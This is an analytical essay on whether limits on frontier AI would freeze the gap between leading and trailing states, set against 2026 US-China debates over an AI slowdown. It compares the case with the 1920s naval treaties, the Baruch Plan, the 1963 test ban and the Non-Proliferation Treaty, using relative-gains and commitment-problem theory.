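# Trailing states' objections to AI limits that would freeze an existing gap

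## What it means for a limit to freeze a gap

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, collected reactions to his proposal. One analyst, Ma Jihua, said that those who are ahead and find it harder to stay ahead "want everyone else to slow down". He saw the proposal as a way to stop competitors from narrowing the technological gap.

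Ma was making the freeze objection, which is the argument that a limit agreed while one state leads would entrench its advantage. The leading state is the one ahead in a technology when someone proposes a limit on it, and a trailing state is any state behind the leader. A state can be both at once, as China is in 2026, when it trails the United States in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) and leads most of the world. Governments raised the same objection over battleships in the 1920s, over nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and over industrial chemicals and greenhouse gases from the late 1980s on.

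Leaders have the opposite complaint. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, warned that if the United States accepted limits on its AI industry, other nations would use the time to catch up or even race ahead. The two sides therefore predict opposite effects from the same general sort of limit. Who is right depends on how one measures the gap, what exactly the limit forbids, and who obeys it.

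### Three measures of a gap

The gap between a leader and a follower can be measured as a difference in level, a ratio, or a time lag, meaning how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. These measures don't always move together. Suppose a leader's stock of AI computing power runs 10, 20, 40, 80, 100 and 120 units over six years, while the follower has 20 units in year four and 40 in year six. Between years four and six, the difference grows from 60 to 80 units and the lag grows from two years to three, but the ratio of the leader's stock to the follower's falls from 4 to 3.

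| | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 80 | 120 |
| Follower | 20 | 40 |
| Difference in level | 60 | 80 |
| Ratio | 4 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Time lag | 2 years | 3 years |

The follower is catching up by the ratio but falling behind by the difference and the lag, since it needed two years for a doubling that the leader once managed in one. If everyone then stopped building, the difference and the ratio would stay the same, but the lag would grow by a year every year because the follower would remain at the level the leader reached in year three.

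The figures quoted for the gap between China and the United States mix these measures. Qi cited Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* put the earlier gap at a double-digit percentage and, by some experts' estimates, more than seven months. Neither number converts into the other. On a test with a maximum score, the percentage gap between two models shrinks as both approach the maximum, even if one always reaches each score seven months after the other.

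### Kinds of limit

A ceiling bars everyone from exceeding the same absolute level. If the leader has 120 units and the follower has 40, a ceiling of 150 lets the leader add 30 and the follower add 110, so the gap can close. A ceiling of 100 would force the leader to give up 20. For AI, the ceiling might apply to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

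A halt keeps every party at its current level, so a leader at 120 and a follower at 40 stay there for as long as it lasts. A fixed ratio allots the parties unequal amounts in a set proportion. At three to one, they could cut to 60 and 20, which would halve the difference between them but still leave the follower with a third of the leader's strength.

An entry ban lets those who already have a capability keep it and forbids others to acquire it. If the threshold is 100 units, the follower may climb to just under 100, but the ban itself does not stop the leader from going on to 500. Of the four designs, this is the only one under which the gap can grow indefinitely even if everyone complies.

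Amodei's slowdown would restrain the speed of improvement without setting a level, so it fits none of these exactly. If only the leader slows down, followers gain on it, but if everyone does, the effect is closer to that of a halt.

Technology denial covers export controls and similar measures by which some states withhold inputs from others. The targeted states do not agree to these measures, so they are not limits in the sense above, but they change how a trailing state interprets any limit that accompanies them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, noted that the essay proposing the slowdown also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Two months earlier, Asia Times had reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American wish for AI talks to fear of losing the race, and expected Washington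 to tighten its controls further. The suspicion has a sound basis, because a ceiling of 150 gives a follower at 40 room to advance only if it can obtain the chips it needs. If it cannot, the ceiling and the export controls together may have the same effect as a halt that binds only the follower.

### Four premises

Behind the freeze objection stand four claims, and it needs all of them:

1. The limit holds the parties' positions in place.
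2. Without the limit, the gap would have closed.
3. The advantage matters to security or wealth.
4. No credible promise will correct it later.

Whether the first claim holds depends largely on how the limit is designed, and otherwise on whether the parties comply. Ma doubted that any company would slow down, and thought each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. McBride and Thierer thought that AI safety agreements would never bind illiberal nations. Both objections express the same worry about cheating, from opposite national sides. Inspection could address it in principle, though McBride and Thierer doubt that states or firms would ever give inspectors deep enough access to their models and data. The objection that a limit would freeze the gap is harder to answer, because it would apply even if every party complied perfectly.

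The second claim is about what would happen without the limit, which nobody can observe once the limit is in force. The best available evidence is a trend, and in 2026 the trend favoured China. The German broadcaster DW described the country as steadily narrowing the gap in model development. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told DW that Chinese developers had kept pace largely by training open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on limited but advanced hardware. The trend may not continue. It is also in tension with the third claim, because evidence that the gap has nearly closed suggests that a limit would preserve only a small lead. A trailing state that cites a gap of 2.7 per cent would need to explain why it also calls that gap intolerable. Its best reply is that it would lose the chance to overtake, which may be worth far more than closing the last few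 per cent.

Few people in the dispute deny that the advantage matters. McBride and Thierer expect countries that control AI and its supply chains to gain strategic power, and Li Yong, another of the analysts in Qi's article, said that American companies and politicians treat AI as the key to continued American hegemony. It is unclear which advantage a given limit would affect. Triolo thought that Chinese enterprises might be putting AI to use faster than American ones. If wealth comes mainly from using AI, a limit on the largest models could freeze the rankings at the frontier but leave the economic contest open.

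### Relative gains

An agreement can make a state better off in absolute terms but worse off compared with its rival. Political scientists call a state's gains or losses compared with others its relative gains. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this idea to explain why states so often refuse to cooperate. No authority above states protects them, so each has to watch how strong the others are becoming. Grieco concluded that a state will turn down or leave an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain more, even if it would gain a lot itself.

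Grieco also gave a formula in which a state's satisfaction with a deal equals its own payoff, minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own, where *k* measures how sensitive the state is to such gaps. In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) works through an example in which a deal brings one state 25 units and its partner 60. With *k* at 0.7, the result is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state barely accepts, although under Grieco's verbal rule it would have refused at once. With *k* at 1, the result is −10 and it refuses. Whether the state accepts therefore depends on how much it minds the gap, and nobody can determine *k* from a government's speeches.

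Lieshout's other criticism bears more directly on technology limits. He argued that Grieco had left out the status quo, meaning what a state can expect if it refuses. A state may loathe an alliance that helps its ally more than itself, but it will still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Applied to a halt, this means the argument depends mostly on the second premise. A halt is a relative loss for a follower that is closing the gap, but a relative gain for one that is falling further behind. And if an unlimited race might end in disaster for both sides, a state could care a great deal about relative gains and still settle for second place.

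Lieshout also held that large differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps in payoffs. If so, the fear of relative loss should be strongest in a close rival such as China. States far behind have less reason to care whether the leader gains more than they do, and more reason to care whether they will get the technology at all.

### The credibility problem

The leader may admit that a limit would favour it and promise to correct this later by disarming, sharing the technology, or reopening the terms in ten years. The credibility problem is the doubt about whether it will keep that promise once the limit binds the other states.

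The standard account comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement must therefore exist that both sides would prefer. Part of his answer was that no court or police force holds states to their agreements, and one of them may later have good reason to break the deal. War can then start without malice or misunderstanding. In Fearon's model of preventive war, the two states know each other's motives perfectly, and the declining one attacks because it foresees the terms it will have to accept when its rival has grown stronger.

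The problem also arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of strength. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press them for more. The result was a war that, on Fearon's reading, both sides wished to avoid.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be before bargaining fails. The side that is about to grow stronger must buy off the other, partly with promises about the future, and it can credibly promise only what it will still be willing to hand over when it is strong. In the simplest case, with patient states, no deal holds if

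Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning a war and *d* is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If war would destroy a fifth, the chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points between one round of bargaining and the next. Smaller and slower shifts leave room for a settlement.

Fearon and Powell were writing about wars, and the roles are reversed for a technology limit. A trailing state that is catching up is the rising power, and by accepting a halt it gives up its rise at once in exchange for the leader's promises. By the time the leader has to keep those promises, the trailing state has lost much of its leverage, which was the prospect of catching up unaided. It has not built its factories, and the leader would be surrendering something valuable to a rival that can no longer threaten to take it. The leader's own statements can deepen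 doubts about its promises. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reported that President Trump, when asked about slowing the industry down, said the United States was leading China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way.

Some terms require less trust than others. A halt that expires on a fixed date leaves the trailing state free to resume without the leader's consent, and if help arrives before the limit takes effect, the trailing state doesn't have to rely on a promise. Fearon also argued that a rising state may avoid an attack by limiting the sources of its new strength, which gives it a reason to do so without being asked.

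Whether states can trade restraint for access to AI depends largely on whether AI adds to a state's power gradually or in a jump. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state achieves it, mainly because of commitment problems. If power arrives that suddenly, a promise to share it afterwards is worth very little. If it comes in small steps, the parties could exchange restraint for access a step at a time, and each could stop if the other did.

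### Telling a sincere objection from a tactical one

A government that fears a frozen gap will use the same words as one that simply dislikes limits. Fearon's paper helps to explain why listening more closely will not tell them apart. He extended a bargaining model by letting one state announce anything it likes, without penalty, before the other makes its demand. Only the first state knows how much it would lose in a war. The other state made the same demand whatever it heard, and the risk of war did not change. If some announcement had led to a softer demand, the first state would have made it no matter how much it stood to lose.

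Better evidence comes from choices that would put a bluffer at a disadvantage. One test is to offer the objector a limit that does not freeze the gap, such as a ceiling well above both parties' current levels, with the necessary chips on open sale. A sincere objector should move towards accepting it, while a tactical one will raise a new objection. Other evidence includes whether the state named its terms in advance and kept to them once they were met, whether it drops the objection after catching up, and how it treats the states behind it in fields where it leads. Cabinet papers are better still, but historians have them for the 1920s and not for 2026.

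Some arguments against limits do not depend on who is ahead. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reported that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "Development is paramount" and that no single concern should be allowed to hold it back. An American could make the same argument, so redesigning a limit to close the gap would not answer it.

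Leaders deserve the same scrutiny. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) judged the American executives by their companies' conduct. It found the companies accelerating in computing power, new models and preparations to sell shares, and concluded that the executives wanted market dominance. This is a weak test of sincerity, because a company that wanted everyone to slow down together, but expected to lose ground by slowing down alone, would also keep accelerating until the others agreed. A better test would be whether the leader accepts terms that bind it first and lets its rivals check that it complies.

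## Naval ratios and the first plan for atomic control, 1921 to 1949

Japanese naval officers objected to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 for freezing the gap between Japan and its rivals. Their surviving internal papers show what they told one another as well as what Japan told its rivals. The treaty limited capital ships, the big-gunned battleships and battle cruisers by which states then measured sea power. Britain, the United States and Japan all planned to build many more of these ships after the First World War. Britain had long been the leading naval power. The United States was carrying out a 1916 programme meant to give it a navy as strong as any. Japan, which trailed both, wanted an "eight-eight fleet" of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers.

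Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington Conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that each power scrap the capital ships it was building, start no new ones for ten years, and then keep to a fixed ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Article IV of the finished treaty, in the text held by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1924), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, or 60 per cent as much.

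Japan's navy wanted a fleet 70 per cent the size of the American one. *From Washington to London* (Asada, 1994) traces the figure to 1907. Japanese planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be at least 50 per cent larger than the defending fleet. With Japan at 60 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.67 times the size of the Japanese, comfortably above that threshold. With Japan at 70 per cent, it would be 1.43 times the size, just below it. By this reckoning, Japan could win a war at 70 per cent but would lose one at 60 per cent. Japanese intelligence reports suggested that American planners also thought they needed a superiority of three to two.

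Japan accepted 60 per cent in exchange for Article XIX, under which the three powers agreed to leave their fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific as they were. This stopped the United States from building up its bases in Guam and the Philippines. The U.S. Naval Institute points out that an American fleet without forward bases would have been weaker by the time it reached battle. Maurer (1994), in *Arms Control and the Washington Conference*, concludes that the trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. The treaty fixed the gap in tonnage but narrowed it in the waters where the two navies expected to fight.

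### The two Katos

The Japanese delegation included two unrelated admirals named Kato, who rarely agreed. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, led the delegation. He had drawn up the eight-eight plan, but in February 1919 he told a parliamentary budget committee that Japan was "simply not up to" a contest with the United States. The world war had persuaded him that a fleet was only as strong as the industry behind it. A ratio would therefore restrain the United States, which could outbuild Japan, and spare Japan a race he expected to ruin it.

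Kato Kanji, a vice-admiral and the delegation's chief naval expert, also reasoned from American wealth but reached the opposite conclusion. Since American factories could turn out warships quickly once a war began, the United States could manage with a modest fleet in peacetime. Japan would have to win early, with the ships it already had. He saw Hughes's plan as a demand to freeze the status quo and replace Japanese supremacy in the Far East with American hegemony. He also argued on principle that Japan, as a sovereign state, was entitled to parity, so 70 per cent was already a concession. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, witnesses saw him in tears, shouting that his war with America had started.

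A higher ratio or weaker American bases could resolve his strategic objection, but only equality could resolve his objection about status.

Kato Tomosaburo overruled him, and died in August 1923. The quarrel went on among their followers. In 1928 a confidential report by a navy committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo found the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous" to Japan. The committee reasoned, as Kato Tomosaburo had, that Japan was so much weaker than Britain and America that it gained by keeping them tied to 10:10:6, even with the smallest share. A dissenting opinion attached to the report predicted that rivalry over the China market would lead to war with the United States. Neither text was meant for foreign readers, so it is hard to dismiss either as a bargaining pose. Both camps agreed that Japan must have 70 per cent in the smaller ships that the treaty had not limited.

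The London Naval Conference of 1930 dealt with auxiliary ships (cruisers, destroyers and submarines). France had refused any limit on them at Washington, and Britain and Japan had since built cruisers while the United States largely had not. Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, put Japan's existing strength at 74 per cent of America's in auxiliary ships and above 80 per cent in heavy cruisers. He called the offer Japan received at London the crust of a pie without the filling. The treaty gave Japan just under 70 per cent in auxiliaries overall but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, although the Americans promised to leave three of theirs unfinished until 1936, which kept the actual figure slightly above 70 until then. Japan got parity in submarines, but at 52,700 tons when its navy wanted 78,000.

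He had a better case at London than in 1922. Japan was ahead of its ratio and the United States was behind. Buckley (1994), in *The Icarus Factor*, notes that the American delegates got Britain and Japan to halt much of their building until the United States could catch up. Several American senators, however, denounced both treaties as British victories, and one thought the defeat of the Spanish Armada insignificant by comparison.

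Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi forced through the London Naval Treaty over the naval staff's objections. In July 1930, Japan's Supreme Military Council told the Emperor that the navy opposed extending the treaty beyond 1936. An assassin fatally wounded Hamaguchi that November, and from 1933 a new navy minister, Osumi Mineo, pushed out the senior officers who had supported naval limits.

### From a ratio to a common upper limit

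In talks in London in October 1934, Japan asked for a common upper limit on the size of every navy. This would have answered the objection to freezing the gap, because the larger navies would have had to scrap ships to meet it. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, refused. On 29 December, Japan gave formal notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to end the ratio system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly so that Japan would not have to act alone, but none agreed.

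Japan left the Washington treaty under the treaty's own terms. Finke (2026), reviewing the exit terms of past treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that after about fourteen years any signatory could end the treaty on two years' notice without giving a reason. A trailing state that feared permanent inferiority therefore knew when it could leave.

Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, gave the American answer that every nation should have equal security, but that this did not require equal armaments. Davis explained the reasoning on 15 January 1936, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. A navy's task depends on distances, coastlines and outlying possessions, so a country that was naturally easy to defend would have far more than it needed for defence if its fleet were equal. "It is not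 possible to change geography", he told the conference. The same calculation lay behind Japan's 70 per cent claim, since an American fleet no larger than Japan's could not have fought its way across the Pacific. Davis instead offered a proportional cut by all the powers, which would have kept the ratio.

Japan left the conference the same day. In a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital archive, a Japanese spokesman blamed the other powers for refusing equality and said that Japan did not intend to build up to the British and American level. His account is open to doubt, because the navy had decided to be rid of the limits four years before Japan proposed a ceiling. In January 1937 Japan also opposed a 14-inch limit on battleship guns, which would have applied equally to every power, because it came without a limit on numbers. Japan then laid down the Yamato class, with 18-inch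 guns. But neither Britain nor the United States ever offered a common ceiling at any level, so it is unknown whether Japan would have signed one.

### Which Kato was right

Both men were forecasting what the fleets would look like without the treaty. Buckley estimates that if all three powers had finished their building programmes, their capital-ship tonnage in 1928 would have been in a ratio of 10 for the United States, 11 for Britain and 9 for Japan. A British Admiralty projection that Maurer reports put Japan further behind, with 16 ships in its eight-eight fleet against 24 modern American ships. By either count Japan would have had more than 60 per cent of American strength.

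| | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|
| Capital-ship tonnage in 1928 if all programmes were finished (Buckley) | 90% |
| Modern capital ships, Admiralty projection (Maurer) | 67% |
| Capital ships under the 1922 treaty | 60% |
| Auxiliary ships before London, Kato Kanji's figure (Asada) | 74% |
| Auxiliary ships under the 1930 treaty | just under 70% |
| Whole fleet in late 1941 | about 70% |
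| Whole fleet in 1944, as Japanese planners forecast it in 1941 | about 30% |

The first two rows favour Kato Kanji, but only if every country would have paid for the ships. Japan was in a recession. Congress was also reluctant to spend, and in the 1920s it did not fund even the navy that the treaty allowed, so it is unclear how much the ratio restrained. Buckley thinks the United States could have afforded another $100 million a year on top of the roughly $350 million it spent on its navy, but preferred not to spend it. Maurer adds that President Harding expected a refusal by the other powers to rally Congress behind a race. If Harding was right, Kato Tomosaburo prevented a race that the failure of the conference would have started. That seems the better reading, though it depends on a guess about how Congress would have reacted.

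Events after the limits lapsed also support him, at least on capacity. Between 1941 and 1944 the United States commissioned ten new battleships and Japan two. The wars in China and Europe drove much of that construction, so it does not prove that the treaty alone had held America back, but it does show how badly Japan would fare in any long contest. Japanese planners forecast that their naval strength would fall from 70 per cent of America's to 30 per cent within three years. That forecast was one argument for fighting in 1941, and it follows the logic of preventive war that Fearon describes.

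The weakest of the freeze objection's four premises in the naval case is that the gap would have closed without a limit. The premise that the limit held positions in place was true of battleships but not of cruisers. Neither side doubted that the advantage mattered. Japan hardly needed to trust any promises, since the ban on new fortifications took effect with the ratio and the treaty included a right to leave. However, the treaty never offered a state that kept its terms a route to a higher ratio.

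### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and by its own later count it held about nine. On 14 June of that year Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as US representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting the whole technology under an international Atomic Development Authority.

The core of the plan came from a report that Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a public-power administrator, had overseen that spring. Its reasoning was that a plant making nuclear fuel for power can also make it for bombs, so inspectors visiting dozens of national plants would always have to guess at each country's intentions. If an international body owned the mines and the dangerous plants, the mere existence of such a plant in national hands would be a violation. Baruch added penalties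 for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them.

The plan would take effect in stages, and most of the dispute was about their order. States would first agree on the treaty, and the Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and begin to take control of them. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over everything it knew about production only once the system, including its penalties, was working. Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it", but he left the timetable for later negotiation.

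He had practical reasons for having the United States give up its bombs last. The country was demobilising, and the Soviet army was by far the largest in Europe. The Soviet Union was also a closed country, where a secret plant might go unnoticed for years. If the controls failed, the United States could not take back the knowledge it had shared.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June with a plan that reversed Baruch's sequence. A convention would first ban the making, keeping and use of atomic weapons. Its parties would destroy their stocks within three months of its entry into force and pass laws against violations within six. Methods of control could be discussed separately, and the veto would stay. To the Soviet government, Baruch's sequence meant opening its territory to surveyors and abandoning its own bomb while the Americans kept theirs, until a body with a pro-American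 majority declared itself satisfied. During the transition, Baruch's plan would work as an entry ban, a design that non-nuclear states would contest in the Non-Proliferation Treaty two decades later. The Americans replied that Gromyko's sequence would disarm the one state known to have bombs and leave all others free to make them in secret.

Both complaints identified a real credibility problem. Under Baruch's sequence the Soviet Union had to trust that the United States would reach the last stage, and under Gromyko's the United States had to trust a ban that nobody could check. On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, never put it into effect.

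By then the Soviet bomb project was well advanced. Stalin had given it the highest priority in August 1945, and its first reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test and with the help of a design obtained by spies. The premise that the gap would close without a limit was correct in this case, and it closed sooner than the United States expected. In the summer of 1949 the CIA had estimated mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. But although the Soviet Union now had the bomb, the gap in numbers was far wider than when Baruch spoke, because the American stockpile had grown to about 170 bombs by the end of 1949.

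Historians disagree about whether a fairer order of steps would have changed the outcome. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), argued that neither government would take the risks needed to make the other safe, and he put much of the blame on the American terms. David Holloway, who drew on Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concluded that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the United States offered. The later talks partly support Holloway. In 1948 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that the ban come first and proposed that the ban and controls take effect together, which removed much of the dispute over sequence. It still would not accept international ownership of the plants, or inspections free enough to find undeclared ones.

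## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the charge of discrimination, 1963 to 1972

In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. Every state that signed took on the same duty, so on paper the treaty favoured nobody. China, a little over a year away from its first bomb, rejected it on 31 July, five days before the three powers signed.

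Taiwan Today's *News from the Mainland* (1963), a hostile account from Taipei, quotes the Chinese government's statement at length. China called the treaty a "dirty fraud" and accused the three powers of trying to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly and bind the hands" of the countries they threatened. It proposed that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons instead. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* called on governments to start by closing foreign military bases, setting up nuclear-free zones, ending trade in weapons and weapons data, and stopping all tests, including underground ones.

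Premier Zhou Enlai argued on 5 September that the ban did little to restrict its sponsors. In the Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai’s Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)* (1963), he says they no longer needed atmospheric tests because they had "already gotten the essential data". By then the United States and the Soviet Union had each carried out about 200 tests above ground or under water, while France had carried out four and China none.

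A newcomer tests to learn whether its first designs work. It can test underground, as France had since 1961, but it then has to dig a shaft or tunnel that will contain the blast, take measurements through rock, and keep the explosion small enough for the site, which is hardest with a hydrogen bomb. States that had already run 200 open-air tests could also check underground results against records that no newcomer had. The ban applied equally to future tests but left in place the advantage gained from past ones. It made becoming a nuclear power more expensive but did not forbid it, and India's first test, in 1974, was underground and complied with the treaty.

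China also resented the way the leaders ranked other states. In a broadcast on 26 July, President Kennedy warned of nuclear weapons in the hands of countries "stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible". According to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), the Chinese envoy at talks in Warsaw complained that Kennedy was acting like a "world overlord".

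In *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, the Indian official Sinha (1964) argued that China had called for total disarmament partly to justify building a bomb when no such agreement followed. Sinha was not neutral, since India had lost a border war to China in 1962, but he had good evidence. China had secured Soviet help with nuclear weapons in 1957 and continued its programme after losing that help in 1959. In October 1963 its foreign minister, Chen Yi, told Japanese journalists that nuclear weapons "are a mark of a first-class power". Kato Kanji had claimed parity in battleships on similar grounds. The complete test ban that China proposed would have kept it out of that class. The nuclear powers never took up the proposal, so we do not know whether China would have honoured it.

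China was right, though, to suspect that it was a target. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, cabled from Moscow on 18 July that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would use the treaty to isolate China, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks.

France already had an atomic bomb but not a hydrogen bomb, and President Charles de Gaulle refused to sign the agreement. Time's *Cold War* quotes him as saying that it "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us". According to Time's *France*, he said that many of the states that had signed had no means of testing anyway, so asking them not to test was like asking someone not to swim across the Channel.

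Kennedy tried to compensate France for what it would lose by signing. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* mentions a letter to de Gaulle that raised the possibility of American nuclear assistance. Zhou cited such an offer as proof that America's allies would get by other means what the treaty denied to China. De Gaulle preferred to keep testing. On 7 October the Ministère des Affaires étrangères' *Dépêche circulaire à tous les postes diplomatiques sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963) prepared French embassies for a campaign against France's planned tests in the Pacific.

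China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and France in 1968, both in the atmosphere. The test ban did not freeze the gap for either country because neither had joined it.

### Two classes of state

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, explicitly gives different duties to different states. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a draft between themselves and submitted it on 24 August 1967 to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that they co-chaired. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, provides the final text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

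Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. China had exploded its first device 26 months before the cutoff. The date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no other state could qualify unless the treaty was amended. Under Article VIII, any nuclear-weapon state in the treaty can block an amendment.

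Articles I and II of the treaty prohibit the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states make them. Non-nuclear states promise not to receive, make or seek help in making them. No article limits how many weapons a nuclear-weapon state may build. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967), V. C. Trivedi, who spoke for India in Geneva, pointed out that Article I prevented a nuclear power from helping a non-nuclear state make weapons but not from helping another nuclear power. He thought this might be an oversight. The final text left this unchanged, and the United States went on helping Britain.

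Under Article III, non-nuclear states must let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, so that nobody can divert it to a bomb. Nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept inspections. No party may export nuclear material, or equipment for producing it, to a non-nuclear state unless the material is subject to inspection.

Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges states that can help others develop it to do so, especially in non-nuclear states and with regard for the needs of poorer regions. Articles I and II create one large exception to this right by covering "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. This rules out explosions for digging canals or harbours, which engineers took seriously in the 1960s. Under Article V, nuclear-weapon states are to make the benefits of such explosions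 available cheaply, without charging for research.

Article VI obliges every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or numerical targets and does not require the parties to reach agreement. The August 1967 draft had mentioned disarmament only in its preamble.

Article X allows a state to leave on three months' notice if it explains what extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". Japan had to give two years' notice to leave the Washington Naval Treaty but did not have to explain why. Article X also provided that, after 25 years, a conference would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods. A state dissatisfied with progress on disarmament could argue for a short extension, but the others could outvote it. In 1995 the conference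 made the treaty permanent.

The UN General Assembly had laid down five principles for such a treaty in resolution 2028 of 1965:

| Resolution 2028 | The treaty of 1968 |
|---|---|
| No loopholes through which nuclear or non-nuclear powers could proliferate | Non-nuclear states may make no weapons; nuclear-weapon states may make more |
| An acceptable balance of responsibilities and obligations | Inspection of non-nuclear states only; a duty on all to negotiate |
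| A step towards disarmament, especially nuclear disarmament | Negotiations with no deadline |
| Provisions that make the treaty effective | Inspectors check Article II, but nobody checks Article I in the nuclear-weapon states |
| No obstacle to regional treaties against nuclear weapons | Article VII protects them |

The text plainly delivers what the Assembly asked for only on regional treaties. The resolution left room for argument because it required an "acceptable" balance, not an equal one. *Telegram from Ambassador Trivedi, 'Non-Aligned Meeting'* (Trivedi, 1967) reports that Brazil's delegate conceded at a meeting of non-aligned delegations that an exact balance was out of reach. He still wanted the nuclear powers to take on some obligations, such as a halt to the arms race and security guarantees.

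### What the critics objected to

Many of the objecting states were concerned first with status. Trivedi told the committee that there was no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". He objected that the draft gave the nuclear powers a licence to keep producing weapons while restricting only unarmed states.

Brazil's João Augusto de Araújo Castro built a theory of world politics on this complaint. In March 1968, as Brazil's delegate in Geneva, he welcomed the latest draft as an improvement but reserved his government's position. Araujo Castro (1971), a speech to students at Brazil's war college, is much harsher. It presents the treaty as the central instrument of a policy of freezing world power, including economic, scientific and technological power as well as military. He revised the speech for the journal *International Organization* as *The United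 Nations and the Freezing of the International Power Structure* (Araujo Castro, 1972).

In the speech he argued that the superpowers were trying to hold the world to two arbitrary dates. One was 24 October 1945, when the UN Charter took effect and gave five states permanent seats on the Security Council. The other was 1 January 1967. He said the treaty treated strong countries as adult and responsible and weak ones as neither, although history gave no reason to think that power brings prudence. He described the Geneva committee's real programme as disarming countries that were already disarmed. He saw the same policy in the rich countries' new concern about population growth and pollution, although hunger threatened most of humanity far more than dirty air.

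The theory fits military rank much better than it fits wealth. Araújo Castro believed the treaty was meant above all to keep West Germany and Japan from getting the bomb. Both had already become leading economies without nuclear weapons, and Japan kept narrowing the economic gap with the United States for two decades after signing.

Trivedi proposed deleting the words "non-nuclear-weapon State" from the article on controls. He wanted inspectors to concentrate on the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, because mines and reactors posed no military danger without them. India would accept wider inspection if it covered every country. He argued that if any states deserved suspicion, it was those that had the weapons. But inspectors under Article III look for material being diverted to bombs, and in a state that may lawfully build bombs they would have no violation to find. Unequal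 inspection follows from the unequal duties in Articles I and II, so it is hardly a separate injustice. It did put a separate burden on industry, since inspectors would enter the nuclear plants of West German firms but not those of their American competitors. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the same inspectors, but as a voluntary step.

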